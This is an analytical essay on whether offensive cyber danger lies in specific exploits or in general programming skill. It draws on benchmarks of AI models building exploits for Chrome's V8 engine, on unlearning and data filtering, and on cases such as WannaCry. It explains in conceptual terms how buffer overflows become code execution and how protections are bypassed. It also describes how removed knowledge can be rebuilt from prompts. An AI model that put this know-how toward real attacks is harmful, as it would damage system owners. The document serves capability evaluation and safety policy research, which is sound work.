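# Where the danger in offensive cyber capability lies: specific exploits or general security skill

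## What a cyberattack requires, and three places the danger could lie

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to make computer systems do things their owners have not permitted, such as exposing private data, giving up control of a machine or taking a service offline. Skilled people have long had this ability, and AI models that write and run code increasingly have it too. Security researchers, AI developers and governments disagree about what makes it dangerous. Some think the danger lies in specific information, such as a flaw in a particular program, the code that exploits it or the layout of a company's network. Whoever holds this information can withhold it. Others think the danger lies in general skill at programming and at taking programs apart, which can produce new information of this kind whenever it is needed. Withholding that general skill would also remove the skill that ordinary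 software work depends on.

### From a flaw to an attack

MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of common software weaknesses, gives a harmless example. A program asks for the user's last name and stores the answer, without checking its length, in an array with room for 20 characters. If somebody types 24 characters, the extra ones spill into the memory next to the array. Programmers call this a buffer overflow; a buffer is a stretch of memory set aside for data.

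A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. The missing length check is an ordinary bug if only the machine's owner can type a name, but it is probably a vulnerability if strangers can send names over a network.

An exploit is input or code that uses a particular vulnerability to cause unauthorized behaviour. The simplest one here is any long name, because the extra characters overwrite something the program needs and the program crashes. A crash is enough for an attacker who wants an outage, but one who wants more has to choose the extra characters so that the overwritten memory holds something useful. This usually gives the attacker only an exploit primitive, a partial capability such as reading from or writing to memory, and the attacker then combines primitives into a full exploit. The usual goal is arbitrary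 code execution, the ability to run any code they choose on the target.

Modern systems make it harder to get from the crash to that goal. They shuffle the positions of a program's parts in memory, add guard values that reveal an overwrite, and block instructions from running in areas meant for data. MITRE says these measures add to an attacker's workload but that none is a complete solution, since exploits frequently use a bug that discloses memory addresses to get past the shuffling. On a well-protected machine, the 24-character name would most likely only cause a crash until the attacker found a way to learn where the program's parts are in memory.

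Dullien defines these ideas more exactly in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. A designer intends a program to move among a certain set of states. A vulnerability is a way to push it into a "weird state" outside that set. The program's own code then keeps running on data it was never meant to handle, and each further input from the attacker acts as an instruction to an unintended computer. An exploit is a program for that computer. Dullien adds that a single vulnerability probably allows infinitely many exploits that reach the same end by different means, so suppressing one exploit leaves many others.

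*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far apart the stages lie. It tested nine AI models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with V8's standard protections switched on. Each model had up to 300 turns per attempt, and each turn was one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. Automatic checks recorded the highest stage each model reached. Eight of the models were on public sale, and the ninth, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was available only to selected partners. The counts below are the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which a model reached a given stage in at least one of three attempts.

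| Stage reached | In terms of the name example | Eight public models (lowest to highest) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | The program reads a name | 38–41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | A long name causes a fault | 5–27 | 37 |
| Primitives inside the engine's own sandbox | Limited control over nearby memory | 0–16 | 35 |
| Primitives outside the sandbox | Control over the program's whole memory | 0–2 | 21 |
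| Arbitrary code execution | The attacker's code runs | 0 | 18 |

Lee and Brumley describe crashes as routine for the public models, which overstates the results somewhat, since two of the eight triggered fewer than seven of the flaws. Results drop much more steeply further down the table. One public model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reached code execution on one vulnerability when run inside OpenAI's own command-line tool. Where Mythos Preview succeeded, it had its first primitives within about 40 turns and needed between 110 and 200 to finish. A benchmark that counts a crash as success would miss most of this difference, and newer tests require more than a crash. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), for instance, sets 45 tasks on the cores of the Linux and Windows operating systems and requires a specific primitive in each. Its Windows check accepts only a write to the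 exact intended address.

A cyberattack takes more than running code on a test machine. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides an attack into four stages: reconnaissance (gathering information about the target), weaponization (finding a vulnerability and writing the exploit), exploitation (launching the exploit), and post-exploitation (keeping control without being noticed). The paper describes weaponization as often the hardest stage, one that can take years against a high-value target. It adds that once somebody packages the exploit into a ready-made framework, people with much less skill can use it.

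### Three layers of knowledge

The attacker in the name example draws on several sorts of knowledge, and the dispute is about which of them is scarce.

Instance details are facts about one vulnerability, exploit or target. Examples include the size of this program's array (20 characters), the lack of any limit on how much can be written to it, what lies beside it in memory, and which machines run the faulty version. These facts are short and exact, but they become useless against anyone who installs a patch.

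Exploitation technique is specialist knowledge of how to turn kinds of flaw into working exploits. Here the attacker needs it to know that an overflow can be used to take control of a program as well as crash it, what sort of neighbouring data is worth overwriting, and why a leaked address helps. The same knowledge applies to other programs with overflows. Dullien observed that practitioners seldom publish it formally and that much of it circulates among them as folklore.

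General skill is the ability to read, write, debug and reason about programs, as people do in ordinary software work. A programmer with this skill can see that an array is too small for its input and can trace a crash to the line that caused it. People need this skill to repair a flaw just as much as to exploit one.

The borders between the layers are not sharp. Reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, is hard to place. Li and colleagues sort cyber knowledge into three levels of hazard, with general computer security at the safe end and the capability to attack power grids at the dangerous end. They put reverse engineering in the middle level, among the "precursors to vulnerability research", and propose removing that level from models. Yet defenders also use reverse engineering to understand malicious software. Someone who counts it as technique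 will think the middle layer contains a substantial amount to remove, while someone who counts it as general skill will think little is left there.

### Finding a vulnerability and exploiting it

Each model that Lee and Brumley tested received a short description of a vulnerability that somebody else had found, along with the patch, which shows where the flaw was. Finding a flaw is a separate task. In the name example, it means reading the code and noticing the missing check, or feeding the program strange inputs until one breaks it.

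A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, and an N-day is one that is publicly known, often with a patch available. Someone has to find a zero-day before it can be used, whereas an attacker who uses an N-day can skip the search and hope that the target has been slow to update.

The evidence on how well AI models exploit vulnerabilities is much better than the evidence on how well they find them, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, and most of them measure exploit construction. They include capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, and cyber ranges, simulated networks for safely attempting multi-step attacks. The version of Mythos Preview that partners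 received in April 2026 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The interval is wide, but even its lower end is a real jump.

Epoch AI had no comparable measure of how well models find vulnerabilities, because existing public tests no longer separated the best models. It did have a count of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws in a search on that scale. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw that is already public may be easier than finding it unaided. Mythos Preview found one low-severity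 vulnerability and reported four false positives in curl, a heavily audited code library that its maintainers had already checked with other AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities and that the newer model's advantage may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

People who withhold details of specific vulnerabilities keep some leverage over a model that is good at exploiting vulnerabilities but poor at finding them, because it has to get those details from elsewhere. If the model is also good at finding vulnerabilities, it can work out the details itself.

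### What each view predicts

If the danger lies in the details of specific flaws and exploits, withholding those details should stop even a capable programmer. Without the flaw's location or a copy of the exploit, the programmer should fail, or at least take so long that the flaw is patched first.

If the danger lies in general skill, the same programmer should be able to recreate what was withheld. An AI model trained only for ordinary software work should be able to do the same, and it should get better at exploitation as its coding improves.

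If the danger lies in specialist technique, some people and models should be strong at everyday programming but get stuck somewhere between finding a crash and building a working exploit. Removing knowledge of those techniques from a model should then leave it stuck at the same point without impairing its coding.

The V8 results count against the simplest form of the first view. All nine models had the same instance details, including the patch, but eight never reached code execution in the main test, so the details were not sufficient. Because every model had them, the results do not show whether they were necessary. The results also do not settle the choice between technique and general skill. The public models stalled where the technique view predicts, but weak general reasoning could produce the same pattern. Lee and Brumley lean towards reasoning as the explanation, because the public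 models did worst on flaws that required them to follow several stages of code optimisation at once, while the type of flaw made little difference for Mythos Preview. This remains an interpretation, since their experiment did not vary specialist knowledge and reasoning separately.

An early version of this dispute followed a real attack that used the same kind of flaw. On 2 November 1988 a self-copying program spread to thousands of machines on the Internet, partly through an overflow in a small service that read its input without checking the length. Six days later specialists met in Baltimore and agreed not to publish their reconstructions of the program's code, because it used too many little-known techniques. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, thought the decision well-intended but called it only "a delaying tactic". Within about a month of the meeting he knew of at least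 eleven reconstructions, and he believed at least ten times as many existed or were in progress, because the necessary skills and tools were so widespread.

The episode supports the view that the danger lies in general skill, but those who rebuilt the code had copies of the finished program, and reconstructing an exploit from a copy is much easier than devising one from nothing. Spafford left almost all source code out of his report so that nobody could make a new worm from it without considerable effort. He saw some value in delaying attackers while some vendors had yet to issue a fix.

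The answer may also depend on the attacker. A packaged exploit provides nearly all the capability of someone who cannot program, so withholding it removes most of the threat that person poses. For an expert, a packaged exploit saves some time. An AI model complicates this distinction because it can supply the general skill an unskilled person lacks.

### Unlearning and data filtering

Developers have two main ways of taking knowledge away from a model, as opposed to training it to refuse requests. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The method of Li and colleagues shows the principle. It adjusts the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

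L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The first term is small when the model's internal activity on hazardous text has moved to a fixed, meaningless pattern. The second is small when its activity on ordinary text is unchanged, and α sets the second term's weight. The developer therefore has to supply two collections of text, one to forget and one to keep. If the model relies on the same internal activity to handle both, lowering one term tends to raise the other.

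With data filtering, the developer intervenes earlier, leaving chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this as the simplest way to shape what a model learns from its data, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that it holds up better than unlearning against later attempts to retrain the knowledge. But filtering needs accurate labels, which are hard to get at scale. One classifier for hazardous biology, cited in *Beyond Data Filtering*, caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data. Filtering whole documents makes such losses worse, because an otherwise useful document may be discarded over a few unwanted lines.

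Both methods assume that a hazard can be identified and removed without losing much else. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that capabilities are hard to define, remove without side effects and trace to particular data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) describes a deeper difficulty with capabilities that arise when a model combines several harmless skills, because then no particular set of training examples contains the hazard. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), standard unlearning also damages performance on benign tasks that share vocabulary, constructs and patterns of reasoning with hazardous ones.

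The three layers meet these conditions to different degrees. Instance details are easy to single out, but removing them from a model achieves little when a user can paste in a description and a patch, as Lee and Brumley did, or when the flaw was discovered after training ended. General skill is what most customers of a coding model pay for. Technique is the only layer whose removal could plausibly reduce the danger without sacrificing too much useful ability. Even so, this specialist knowledge is closely related to the debugging and low-level programming skills that developers want to keep, more closely than the usual view holds to be the case in biology.

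## Theoretical arguments, and the comparison with biology

Three arguments support the view that general security skill, rather than knowledge of specific exploits, makes an attacker dangerous. An attacker can work out an exploit from the program it targets (derivability). Details of old flaws become less useful, while programmers keep introducing new ones (renewal). Building an exploit also involves much of the same work as fixing a bug (shared operations). Removing knowledge from an AI model is usually thought more likely to work in biology, because the danger there depends on fewer facts, which are slow to rediscover and stay useful for a long time. All of these arguments rest partly on assumptions about how quickly people patch software, how long experiments take and how much an AI model can work out unaided, which only measurement can settle.

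### Derivability

Dullien's account of exploits as programs for an unintended computer builds on an older idea. *What are Weird Machines?*, a short history hosted by Dartmouth College, traces the term "weird machine" to a talk that described advanced exploitation as finding a machine inside the target and programming it with crafted inputs.

This machine's instructions come from the program itself. When the program's ordinary code runs on corrupted data, each piece of it affects memory in some way, and the attacker can use each effect as an instruction. No manual lists these instructions, so the attacker has to infer what they do from the program and from the state in which the flaw leaves it. This is laborious, but it needs no outside source. Someone who has the program and knows how to reach the flaw can, in principle, derive everything they would have learned from a withheld exploit.

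Dullien illustrates this with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of numbers, each pair consisting of a password and a secret. Anyone who sends a stored password gets its secret back, and the server then deletes the pair. The numbers are 32 bits long, so there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords. His security rule is that an attacker should do no better than guessing:

P(attacker obtains the secret) ≤ n / 2^32

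Here n is the number of messages the attacker sends. Dullien wrote two versions of the server that do the same job. One keeps the pairs in a plain table and searches it from top to bottom. The other keeps them in linked lists, where each entry also holds the address of the next. He then imagined an attacker who could stop the server at any moment and flip a single bit almost anywhere in its memory.

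Flipping one bit of an address is enough to defeat the linked lists, because the server then reads the wrong cells as if they were an entry, and a few ordinary messages make it release the defender's secret. A flip gains the attacker almost nothing against the plain table. Dullien proves that an attacker who can't flip a bit could match any successful attack on the table by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, which add little more than two in a million to the chance of success.

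The attacker learned everything needed against the linked lists by reading the server's code. Studying the system would not reveal the password, because the defender picks it at random. So derivability covers ways round a check but not secrets that the target keeps.

The argument also depends on attackers being able to test guesses quickly and without alerting anyone. An attacker with a copy of the target can run it on a private machine, see within seconds whether a guess was right, inspect the memory after a failure and try again. The AI models that Lee and Brumley tested on V8 worked this way.

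An answer can be derivable in principle and still be very hard to find. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it for most positions. Dullien stresses that an attacker does not know in advance how many states the unintended computer can reach or how much it can do. He also lists memory errors that large parts of the security and computer science communities considered useless to attackers until somebody exploited them, including flaws in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, and random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. These cases support the view that exploits can be derived, since somebody did find them. But they also suggest that general skill is often not enough, because many skilled people looked at the same errors and saw no way to use them.

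An attacker also needs a copy of the program. Anyone can download a web browser, but software that runs only on a bank's own servers is much harder to obtain. An attacker who can only probe it from outside gets slower feedback and risks being noticed.

### Renewal, and what Rice's theorem adds

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders, and compared software security with other fields. They write that software makers can often produce a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. They also describe the supply of new vulnerabilities as constant, and think finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

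If they are right, a collection of exploit details starts losing value as soon as someone compiles it, while the skill to develop new exploits keeps its value. This matters particularly for AI models, because people use a model for months or years after its training data was collected. Deleting information about the flaws known at that date removes knowledge that patches were already making obsolete.

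However, temporary secrecy is more useful when exploits have a short life, because the secret has to last only until most users have installed the patch. One of Shevlane and Dafoe's interviewees, who had built and released a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. The renewal argument therefore weakens the case for removal as a lasting safeguard, but not the case for short delays. It also fails for devices that nobody patches, because an old flaw stays useful for as long as the device runs.

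Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. "Never releases a secret without the right password" is a property of this kind, so nobody can build a checker that accepts every safe program, rejects every unsafe one and always finishes. This limit does not by itself guarantee an endless supply of new flaws.

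The theorem does not imply that every program has flaws, or that nobody can prove a particular program safe. Dullien, for example, proved that the bit flip gives an attacker no significant advantage against his plain-table server, assuming the server was secure before the flip. A checker can still be very useful if it sometimes answers "unknown" or rejects some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones.

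Two technical points weaken the link further. First, Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, whereas real computers have a finite number of states that someone could in principle check one by one. In practice, there are too many to check. Dullien's toy computer has 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, which allows 2^2,097,152 different memory contents, a number with more than 600,000 digits. Second, the theorem does not cover how a program does its work, which can affect whether it is exploitable. Dullien's two servers have the same intended behaviour, but a bit flip makes only one of them exploitable.

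In theory, attackers have one advantage over defenders. An attacker who tries every input in turn will eventually find a harmful one if it exists, while a defender who has found none so far has not proved that the program is safe. But this search can take longer than the age of the universe, so we can infer little about real attacks from the theoretical advantage.

Human error keeps introducing vulnerabilities as people write and change code. Dullien considers it probably the most common source of weird states. That is an empirical claim about how people make software, and it could stop being true. The supply of vulnerabilities may shrink if developers use AI tools to find flaws before release. Mythos Preview found little in curl, which hints that the supply can shrink somewhat in heavily checked code. But AI tools also let people write new code faster than anyone checks it. The value of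 withholding a flaw also depends on how soon somebody else would find it, which researchers can estimate only from records of real vulnerabilities.

### Repairing a flaw and exploiting it

The easiest way to judge the shared-operations argument is to follow two people through the same task. Suppose both start with the program that has room for a 20-character name and know only that it sometimes crashes.

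| Step | Programmer repairing the flaw | Exploit developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Finds a name that crashes the program every time | Does the same |
| Find the cause | Traces the crash to the line that copies the name without checking its length | Does the same |
| Read the damage | Looks at which neighbouring data changed | Also works out which characters ended up where |
| Test an explanation | Predicts that a shorter name will do no damage, and tries it | Predicts that a different long name will do different damage, and tries it |
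| Act on it | Adds a length check | Designs a name whose damage is useful |
| Deal with protections | Seldom has to, and may find that guard values help by revealing the overwrite early | Often needs a further flaw that discloses memory addresses |
| Check the result | Confirms that long names fail safely and ordinary ones still work | Confirms that the exploit works reliably |

A programmer and an attacker both need to understand how code responds to input. They do nearly the same work until they act on that understanding, when the programmer changes the code and the attacker changes the input. A model that could not do the shared work would be a poor programming assistant. Dullien's paper explains that a programmer controls the code and treats the input as data, while an attacker, who cannot change the code, treats the code as data and uses the input as the program. Dullien notes that there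 is no mathematical distinction between these two points of view.

The disagreement is about how much specialist knowledge the later steps require. They may depend mostly on general reasoning because, in Dullien's account, every vulnerability creates a computer that nobody has programmed before, and a memorised exploit for another program will not run on it. Attackers also tend to leave this awkward computer as soon as they can. Dullien thinks they prefer to take control of the processor's instruction stream because its instructions are well understood, and ordinary programming ability is then enough for much of what remains.

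Dullien's discussion of protections, however, suggests that specific knowledge matters. When a new protection blocks one method of attack, an attacker may have to invent a workaround only once and can then reuse it against the same target. Dullien presents this as a weakness of such protections. It also means that someone who already knows the workaround has a head start over an equally good programmer who has to invent it. Removing that knowledge from a model would take away the head start, and the loss would matter more on systems that combine several protections.

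Defenders do some of the later steps too. A team with hundreds of crash reports has to judge which crashes an attacker could turn into exploits, so that it can fix those first. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model without a detailed understanding of vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in new settings. Li and colleagues accept that removing dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmful and beneficial uses) may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they single out cybersecurity. They suggest that developers give ordinary users the altered model and give the original to vetted experts, such as approved security professionals. These are reasons to expect some harm to defenders, but how much is an empirical question, and it depends on how well a developer can remove a model's ability to do the later steps without affecting the earlier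 ones.

### Who benefits from publication

Removing knowledge from a model is like deciding not to publish it, and Shevlane and Dafoe's framework for such decisions helps explain why security and biology differ. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers could understand and apply it. For defenders, they consider whether an effective fix exists, how many people would work on it, and how hard it would be to distribute.

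Publication therefore helps some attackers much more than others. People with very little ability cannot use the knowledge, and the most capable could have discovered it themselves. Those in between gain the most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on the kind of knowledge. Finished exploit code extends the zone to less skilled attackers, because running the code takes hardly any expertise. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, the zone also includes highly skilled attackers, since almost nobody else would have found it independently.

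Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers would often find a software vulnerability even if it weren't published, and defenders can usually fix it, so publishing it after warning the software maker tends to help defence. They contrast this with research on how to make pathogens. Some viruses, such as HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing more about them may not help defenders much. They see nuclear engineering as an even clearer case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

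Their most useful example here concerns door locks. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master-key systems. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing such a flaw would have been normal practice in software, but nobody can send an update to millions of metal locks. The case suggests that the decision to publish a flaw should depend mainly on how easily defenders can apply a fix, and some computer equipment is closer to a lock than to a web browser in this respect.

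Shevlane and Dafoe reason from examples and did not measure patching times or rediscovery rates. They warn that conclusions from one field may not carry over to another, and they wrote before AI models could build exploits like those in the V8 tests. A capable model affects both ends of the Goldilocks zone. It can supply the skill to apply a published detail to people who previously lacked it, and it may also rediscover the detail, which makes withholding less useful. Removing details from a model should therefore matter most while the model can use them but can't work them out. Models may pass through that stage quickly in software as they improve, but stay in it longer in biology if rediscovery requires experiments.

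### The case that biology is different

The case for narrow removal in biology starts with slow feedback. Cells and organisms take time to grow, so a failed attempt can waste days or weeks as well as materials, and a mistake with a dangerous agent can harm the experimenter. Mythos Preview's longest successful runs took 200 turns. If each turn had been a week-long experiment, a run would have taken almost four years.

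The next claim is that working procedures are scarce. A laboratory protocol specifies many conditions that somebody found by trial and error, and if only a few documents record them, a developer can leave those documents out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but works badly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Their success in filtering biology-related text from small models' training data fits this hypothesis, although they did not test it on cyber knowledge.

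O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that good data for retraining a filtered model on hazardous biology would be hard to get. They note that Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and test questions, which contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. This is weak evidence that biology differs from cybersecurity, because the $200,000 also covered the cyber and chemistry material.

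The last claim is that biological details stay useful, whereas a patch can make an exploit worthless within weeks. A fact about a pathogen remains true after everyone knows it. A new vaccine or treatment can reduce the danger, but developing one usually takes far longer than patching software.

| | Software vulnerabilities and exploits | Dangerous biological agents | What the contrast rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
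| Feedback speed | Often seconds, on a private copy of the program | Often days or weeks, in a laboratory | Everyday practice in both fields, with exceptions where an attacker has no copy |
| Shelf life of a detail | Often weeks once a patch exists, but years on equipment nobody updates | Often indefinite, unless a vaccine or treatment arrives | Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, plus patching speeds that researchers can measure |
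| Ease of re-derivation | The program contains the answer, though finding it may be hard | Some facts require an experiment | Logic for the principle, measurement for the difficulty |
| Overlap with benign work | Large for understanding a flaw, disputed for the last steps of exploitation | Large for general biology, supposedly small for a few hazardous procedures | An empirical question that depends on where a developer draws the line |
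| Value to defenders | High, because it shows what to patch | High where a treatment is feasible, low where it is not | Shevlane and Dafoe's examples |

The feedback row is the best supported, and much of the re-derivation row follows from it. The overlap row is the least supported, even though the case for removal depends heavily on it. Medicine and vaccine research use much of the same biology as weapons work, so a developer has to find procedures that are important to an attacker but to almost no one else. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) notes that some proponents of unlearning assume a developer can successfully target topics such as synthetic biology for removal.

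### Reconstruction and tacit skill in biology

A model may be able to rebuild knowledge that a developer has removed. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a simple example. A model knows some basic facts ("axioms") and some concepts built from them ("theorems"). A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is a big, striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer deletes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still has to know what "big" and "striped" mean in order to discuss zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat in the prompt, and the model can reason about tigers again.

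The same would happen with a model that had never seen the word "tiger" in training, which is the most thorough removal possible. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge still has to filter users' prompts and the model's answers. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment on how often a model succeeds. O'Brien and colleagues did find that their filtered models could still use biological information supplied in the prompt, but a user who supplies that information already has it. Recovering information that the user also lacks would be a harder test.

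An exploit is close to a theorem, because it follows from the code of a program that the attacker can read and run. Whether a particular mutation helps a virus to spread is closer to an axiom, because somebody has to observe it, and reasoning from textbook biology can't guarantee the right answer. If a developer removes such a fact, a model may be unable to recover it without an experiment. Removal therefore has a firmer theoretical basis in biology than in software, but only for facts that a model cannot predict from related ones.

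The number of facts like that is an empirical question, and it may fall as models improve. A model that has learned from thousands of related experiments might predict the result of a new one well enough to reduce the number of trials a person needs. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* raises a similar possibility in chemistry, where a model that has lost one synthesis route might work out another by combining harmless knowledge. The paper presents this as a risk but does not estimate its likelihood. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a benchmark that tests whether a model can recover a removed fact by reasoning, for instance by inferring it backwards from its consequences or recognising it under another name.

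Biology also depends on tacit skill, the practical know-how that people acquire in a laboratory and seldom write down. Developers cannot filter this skill out of training data, or make a model unlearn it, if it was never in the text. If tacit skill is the main obstacle for would-be attackers, removing written details would reduce the danger less than supporters of removal assume. An AI model might also replace part of this skill by diagnosing failed experiments from a user's description. The danger would then come partly from a general ability that honest researchers also want. Only trials with people doing laboratory work can show how much tacit skill limits attackers and how much of it a model can replace.

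### The narrow parts of cyber

Cybersecurity also has details that behave like axioms, and passwords are the clearest example. In Dullien's toy server, the attacker can derive a way around the check but never the password, and a company's login details can't be derived either. Removing knowledge from a model does little to protect them, because a model that never saw the passwords contains no knowledge of them to remove. An attacker who wants them has to steal them, buy them or trick someone into revealing them. Their owners can do far more to protect them than an AI developer can.

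Knowledge about industrial systems is a better candidate for removal. A controller in a power station or a factory may run software that outsiders cannot download, use a protocol with little public documentation, and operate equipment whose physical behaviour an attacker must understand to damage it deliberately. Testing a guess may require the hardware itself. Patches may arrive slowly because operators are reluctant to stop a working plant. On feedback speed, shelf life and ease of re-derivation, such systems are closer to the biology column of the table than to the software column. Removing this knowledge would affect few ordinary programmers, but it would hinder the engineers who defend these plants.

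Rare techniques against modern defences are the most disputed case. The V8 tests did not establish whether the public models stalled because they lacked specialist techniques or general reasoning. If the models lacked a few ideas that appear in a small number of documents, a developer could hold future models at the same point by filtering those documents out of the training data. Filtering would achieve little if the models were instead unable to reason through a long chain of steps, because a later model with better reasoning could work out the ideas itself. According to Dullien, practitioners keep much of their knowledge as folklore, so the relevant documents are scarcer than usual. This favours filtering, but it also means that models may already be learning exploitation without those documents.

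## What real attacks relied on

In recorded attacks, many attackers waited for somebody else to publish or leak an exploit, then kept using it long after a patch existed. Fewer found flaws that nobody else knew about and used them quietly for months. AI models have also broken into real organisations. In most known cases they needed no advanced exploit, because the targets had weak passwords or pages that required no password.

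### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is the best evidence that a single exploit can be dangerous in itself. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly developed it to exploit a flaw in Windows network file sharing. It let an attacker run any code on another computer without its user opening a file or clicking a link.

Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an exploit for it among a set of stolen NSA tools. On 12 May a program named WannaCry began using the exploit to copy itself between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and hospitals in Britain had to turn patients away.

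By then the patch had been out for 59 days, but it protected only the machines it had been installed on. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, observe that users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer. The owners of some older machines had no patch to install, because Microsoft had ended routine support for Windows XP in 2014 and offered the public a fix only after the outbreak began. WannaCry also spread without anyone having to pick each victim, because every infected machine searched for others to infect. A modest share of unpatched computers was therefore enough to keep it spreading.

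The leak's own contribution is harder to judge. A skilled developer could have started work on an exploit in March, since the patch showed where the flaw was. But no mass attack on this flaw came to light in the 31 days between the patch and the leak, and WannaCry followed 28 days after the leak. The attackers could clearly program, and the US and British governments attributed the attack to North Korea, but the attackers' own code was much cruder than the exploit it carried. It first tried to contact a certain web address and stopped if it got an answer, so a researcher sharply slowed the outbreak by registering that address. These attackers had not produced an equivalent exploit through general skill, at least by May.

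They may simply not have tried, of course, and once a free exploit turned up they had no reason to. EternalBlue also existed only because very skilled people had made it. The NSA kept the details secret for as long as it could and then lost control of them through theft. Anyone can copy a finished exploit in seconds, whereas copying the skill of the people who wrote it takes years of training. (An AI model is an exception, since a thief who steals the model gets its skill as well.)

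### Attacks before and after disclosure

WannaCry fits a wider pattern in which attacks multiply once a flaw becomes public. Bilge and Dumitras measured this in *Before We Knew It* (2012), using records from 11 million Windows computers in ordinary use. The computers all ran software from Symantec, the antivirus company where both researchers worked.

The researchers started from published vulnerabilities and listed the malicious programs that Symantec had linked to each one. Antivirus records gave them the digital fingerprints of those programs' files. They then searched records of about 300 million files that users had downloaded since February 2008 to see when each malicious file first appeared. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was published, they had found a zero-day attack.

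The study found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before they were disclosed. For 11 of them, a search of public reports found no earlier sign of a zero-day attack. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before on average. Attackers used 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied.

After disclosure, the number of attacks exploiting these flaws rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting them rose by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Some of the new files were probably repackaged old ones, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains such a large increase. They think other criminals were building proven exploits into their own programs.

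The largest of these increases may be overstated. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, and the two measures may not catch the same fraction of attacks. It is also unclear which details the newcomers used. Public databases listed a release date for a public exploit in only four of the 18 cases, each within a day of disclosure. In the rest, attackers might have copied an exploit from an earlier attack, bought one, or developed one from the description or the patch. Still, only an enormous measurement error could account for all of a thousandfold increase.

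This suggests that many more people could use a flaw somebody had pointed out than could find and exploit one themselves. Prices are further evidence of this. Industry sources cited by Bilge and Dumitras valued a new vulnerability at between $5,000 and $250,000, and some buyers paid in instalments that stopped if a patch appeared. Nobody would pay that much if any competent programmer could produce an equivalent in an afternoon. But the price partly reflects skilled work, so it should fall if an AI model can do the same work cheaply.

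Attackers also behave as if a specific exploit will soon stop working. In 2011, somebody broke into the security company RSA with an exploit hidden in a file, and sent that file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Bilge and Dumitras read this as an attempt to use the exploit as much as possible while it still worked.

Later attacks fit the pattern less well. The security company Rapid7 (2024) examined the vulnerabilities behind widespread attacks in 2023 and early 2024. For 23% of them, a single adversary used a zero-day in a well-planned campaign to break into dozens or hundreds of organisations at once, often with tools it had built itself. These attackers did the mass damage before the vulnerabilities were disclosed, so withholding details from publication would not have slowed them down.

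### From disclosure to exploitation

Most published vulnerabilities never appear in a recorded attack. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) compared about 76,000 vulnerabilities published from 2009 to 2018 with records of attacks and found that attackers had used roughly 5%. A developer who removed every published vulnerability from a model's training data would therefore mostly remove details that attackers ignore.

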